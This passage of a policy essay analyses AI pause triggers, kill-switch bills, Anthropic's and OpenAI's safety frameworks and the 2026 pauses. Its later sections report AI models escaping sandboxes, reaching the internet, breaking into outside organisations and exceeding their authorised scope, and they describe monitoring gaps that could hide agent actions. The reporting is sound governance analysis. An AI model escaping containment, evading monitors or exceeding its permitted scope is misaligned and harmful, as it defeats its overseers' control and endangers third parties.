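| EU duties for high-risk systems | The duties apply on the new dates | Another EU law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development stays paused | A new federal law, or weak rules written quickly |

Under the Kill Switch Act and the Anthropic-backed draft, officials would not even need an override. The U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act also attaches no consequence to missing the 90-day deadline for the rule that would make companies maintain a way to shut down their models. An unsympathetic administration could therefore leave the whole scheme unused without repealing any of it. Congress could instead put the requirement to maintain a shutdown method in the statute and let the secretary fill in the details later.

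The superintelligence bill has the firmest default. Although Congress usually moves too slowly to keep up with AI developers, that slowness would protect a pause once it was law, since lifting it would take a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature. But supporters would have to get the bill past the same obstacles first. The bill's weak point is that an administration that wanted to end the pause could have the new department write lenient rules.

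Congress can also override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would block state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reports for CQ Roll Call. If the bill became law, California's legislature might be unable to save a state trigger, even one that was well drafted and popular with Californians.

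### When the lock protects a mistake

A trigger that is hard to override can be no better than the judgement of the people who wrote it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, sets out the democratic objection that one generation's consent seems to pre-empt the next's. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who now begs them to untie him. With AI, the later legislature may well know more, because lawmakers who set a threshold in 2027 could not know which abilities of a 2030 model would turn out to be harmless.

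*Ulysses Unbound*, in its chapter on constitutions, notes that Spinoza admired the Persians for having laws that even the king could not repeal, and that he cited the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel. There, officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but the king. Daniel prays as usual, and Darius, who likes him, spends the day looking for a way out but has to send him to the lions. Darius could not repeal the decree, even though it was wrong because the officials had sought it for a private purpose. A large developer could likewise help to write an AI threshold that its smaller rivals would reach first.

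Some of the triggers that took effect were also badly designed. The 2013 cuts fell on good and bad programmes alike, and the Congressional Budget Office expected them to reduce employment by about 750,000 jobs by the end of that year. Several state abortion bans had exceptions so unclear that doctors did not know when they could treat a woman with a dangerous pregnancy, and legislators in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas amended theirs in 2023. Many of these laws had passed while *Roe* prevented them from taking effect, so careless wording did no harm at the time. AI triggers could be drafted just as carelessly, because sceptics may vote for one they expect never to see used and have little reason to read it closely.

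Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related point in criticizing the AI Kill Switch Act. He told the libertarian magazine Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that mandates can produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. He also thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the shutdown power than to stop an attack with it. The first argument is plausible for a duty to keep a shutdown mechanism, since a company could build the cheapest one that passes inspection. It is less persuasive for a threshold that triggers a costly response, because a company gains by staying well clear of it. The second argument is a reason to limit officials' discretion, and a rule fixed in advance does that better than a broad power.

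A firm rule can still allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set different responses for different circumstances. "No flood relief, period" is a rule of the first kind, while an AI trigger with a different response for each level of evidence is one of the second.

How firm the lock should be depends on the response. Let *w* be the chance that the trigger is mistaken and the model harmless, and let *f* be the chance that officials under pressure would waive a correct trigger. Suppose that a justified response prevents all the harm, and that officials who were free to choose would always waive a mistaken trigger. On average, a lock then avoids (1 − *w*) × *f* × the loss from a miss, and adds *w* × the loss from a false alarm. The table sets *w* at 50% and *f* at 40%,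 and uses the same invented losses as before.

| Response | Loss from a lock | Gain if a miss costs $100 billion | Gain if a miss costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, costing $2 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| One-year halt, costing $50 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |

The delay is worth locking in on either estimate. The halt is worth locking in only if a miss would be extremely harmful, so people who disagree about how bad the worst case would be will also disagree about whether officials should be free to waive a halt. The calculation assumes that officials would waive every mistaken trigger. They would actually leave some in place, so the lock is somewhat better than the calculation suggests.

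A legislature could therefore make the first weeks of a response nearly automatic and leave later steps to be decided separately. Meeting the trigger would start a short delay without anyone's approval, and only a published waiver with an expiry date could lift it. Extending the delay into a long halt would require a new decision based on evidence gathered in the meantime. Officials who gave in to pressure during the delay would have to do so publicly, and if the trigger was a mistake, one model would be delayed by a few weeks.

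## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were crossed

Frontier developers began making conditional commitments in 2023, when none of their models came near the thresholds, and the conditions for some of those commitments have since been met. The commitments appear in published safety frameworks, which set out the capability thresholds a developer will test for and the safeguards it will apply at each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

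No AI law has yet made a developer stop at a capability threshold, so company frameworks are the closest thing to a trial of such a law. They are a less strict test than a law would be, because the company sets the threshold, measures its own model and can rewrite the framework afterwards.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises its central promise as a pause in development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened some details. After finishing one full round of testing three days late, for example, it doubled the interval between rounds to six months. But it kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

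The policy worked roughly as intended in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help a novice to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Eight days before applying them, however, it had loosened the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined and skilled employee.

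Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

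Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 has no threshold for entry-level research, but it has one for models in a position to sabotage important work and recommends a similar written case for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also turned the old requirements for the most dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

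| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic explains in a risk report why the benefits justify going ahead |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements | Company plans, plus more ambitious recommendations for everyone |
| Rivals' behaviour | Rarely relevant | Determines whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It described its earlier promise as applying regardless of what rivals did. That slightly overstates how unconditional the promise was, because by 2025 a footnote already allowed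 Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the earlier pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
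| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | None |
| Not enough information | None stated, so Anthropic uses its judgement |

The duty no longer applies if even one close competitor lacks demonstrably strong safeguards. If Anthropic had five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having such safeguards, all five would have them only 33% of the time.

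ARI counts changes like this one as backsliding, and Transformer headlined its coverage "The end of voluntary pauses". A company gives up little by pausing when all its rivals pause too, so a pledge to pause matters most when they don't. Version 3.0 withdrew the pledge in those circumstances. In Anthropic's defence, Karnofsky had recommended an escape clause from the beginning. But the case for using one here depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer, and Anthropic is a poor judge of that.

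The more serious flaw is how the policy handles uncertainty about rivals. An escape clause of Karnofsky's kind holds a company to its promise unless it can point to a dangerous rival, whereas version 3.0 gives Anthropic no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about all its rivals, which it will seldom have.

Anthropic added some obligations in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model, an outside expert must review the full text. If Anthropic justifies going ahead on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice of reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a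 policy.

### OpenAI's rules for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a one-line goal.

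The framework addresses risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage figure is at least a hundred times the one in California's definition of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. OpenAI must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

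The framework also has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- admits publicly that it is making the change
- remains more protective than the other developer, and shares information to prove it.

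This is a better escape clause than Anthropic's, because the safeguards stay in place until OpenAI has made its case. The last condition also prevents a downward spiral between two companies that both have the clause. Each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's, so neither could lower them first. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

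The weak point is the judgement about overall risk. If eight companies in turn each raised the total by 10%, and each called its own share negligible, the total would more than double. OpenAI did not rely on this clause for Astra, so nobody has yet seen how strictly the company would apply it.

### How Astra reached the threshold

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did not halt Astra's development, but it introduced stricter isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights, and stopped any Astra work that did not yet meet the new rules. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the rules, but many other workloads were still waiting (OpenAI, *Pacing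 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

Stronger evidence soon followed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and chained them to run commands on the computer behind it. It also used two previously unknown flaws in a test meant to measure its skill with known ones. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical, making it the first model to pose such a risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

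The whole process, from "cannot rule out" to release, took 27 days. Whether OpenAI kept its promises depends on which one is in question.

| What OpenAI had written | What it did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused part of the work, and wrote new controls while the rest continued |
| Have adequate safeguards during development | Judged that it did |
| Have adequate safeguards before release | Judged that it did, and restricted the most dangerous uses |
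| Expect to update the framework before any model becomes Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but apparently published none before the finding |

OpenAI can argue that it never broke the rule about halting, because the rule applies only to Critical models and the new controls were in place by the time it found that Astra was one. But OpenAI made that finding and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, four days after restarting its largest training run. A rule that applies only after a formal finding gives the developer time to prepare while the result is uncertain, 25 days in this case, and lets it decide when to make the finding. A law could close this gap by requiring a halt as soon as testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic used that trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

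The promise of adequate safeguards is harder to assess. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI never said how sure it had to be that they did. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker with 20 independent jailbreaks would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. Behind the refusals, OpenAI has automated filters, account checks and monitoring that may well catch the attacker, but the framework gives no figure for how often they must.

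The evidence about safeguards during development is better. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring worked, and the harm appears to have been slight. But the isolation failed in much the way that OpenAI had spent August trying to prevent, so the company seems to have judged the training environment ready too soon.

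### What actually stopped work

The companies held back several times between July and November 2026, mostly because something had already gone wrong.

| What stopped | How long | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | The Critical threshold |
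| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | The research model's escape |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Internal tests of behaviour |

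Models most often learn to cheat or get around restrictions during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the breach and the evidence about Astra. But the two-week pause was probably not a response to the threshold. If it began within days of OpenAI discovering the breach in late July, it ended before the first worrying results on Astra.

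The framework did not require OpenAI to stop after the breach. The breach did not involve Astra, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is debatable whether an evaluation counts as deployment. OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach, but it had not used them in the test. The accident happened because a capable model was run in a poorly protected environment, which a threshold based on ability does not measure.

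Anthropic's pause reveals more about motives than OpenAI's. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some work for several weeks, so the pause may have begun before it said it didn't need one. In July it had admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. No threshold in version 3.0 applied.

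The pause of 20 September came closest to a general halt. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to test its defences with teams of its own agents. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

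GPT-6.1 Astra is the one case in which a company gave up a planned product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. To its credit, OpenAI did this without an accident prompting it. However, the decision was based on the model's behaviour, while the framework's thresholds concern ability. OpenAI also gave up little, since it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months.

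All the pauses of known length were short. If ability doubles every four months, a company that stops entirely falls about 6% behind its rivals after 11 days and about 8% behind after two weeks. After a year-long stop, its rivals would have eight times its ability. The actual pauses were partial, so the companies lost even less ground. The pauses show that a leading company will accept a delay of a few weeks to fix a specific fault, especially when the public is watching, but they are poor evidence that one would accept the open-ended pause Anthropic used to promise.

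### Pausing by default

OpenAI's most carefully designed conditional commitment is in its operating procedures. Automated monitors watch its most capable models as they work and alert staff to suspected security breaches. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if no breach has been confirmed. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches, which is a substantial expense for the company.

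It had a live test on 20 September, when the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind, which makes the result less impressive. It has since added a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has a similar tool that automatically ends a task if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

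These rules have held up better than the frameworks, probably because following them causes so little disruption. Stopping one training run for an hour upsets nobody outside the company and doesn't force an executive to choose between the rule and a product launch.

### What company pledges predict about laws

A law might hold where Anthropic's policy did not. Anthropic changed its policy with the approval of its own board, whereas undoing a law takes the agreement of far more people. A law would also remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for its change. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none of them would lose ground to another by meeting it. Anthropic itself says its recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies decided which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof was good enough.

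Such a law could revive Anthropic's duty to delay, since the policy imposes one when all close rivals have strong safeguards. That would not work if one of those rivals was a Chinese developer outside the law. Fear of unregulated rivals undid the pledge, and a similar fear of other countries could undo a statute.

Other weaknesses carry over to laws more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached a threshold, or came close to one, before they had decided what it required, much as the EU reached its deadline for high-risk systems before the technical standards were ready. OpenAI's undefined "sufficiently" would cause the same trouble in a statute. But two companies are a small sample, and they are hardly independent cases, since both were competing for the same customers.

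California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, and said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the rule about halting, includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI (2026)). Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce only the less demanding documents.

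Some campaigners conclude that the effort spent on frameworks should have gone into direct regulation, such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Their opponents reply that proposals to slow AI down have made even less progress, while testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards have spread from the companies into laws in California, New York and the EU. Both claims can be true, because legislatures have adopted the testing and the paperwork, but so far none has adopted the companies' promise to stop.

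Judging by its reported terms, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not contain that promise either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. None of those terms is a trigger, because they apply continuously and attach no consequence to any particular event. If an auditor found a company's controls inadequate for its newest model, the company could still release it.
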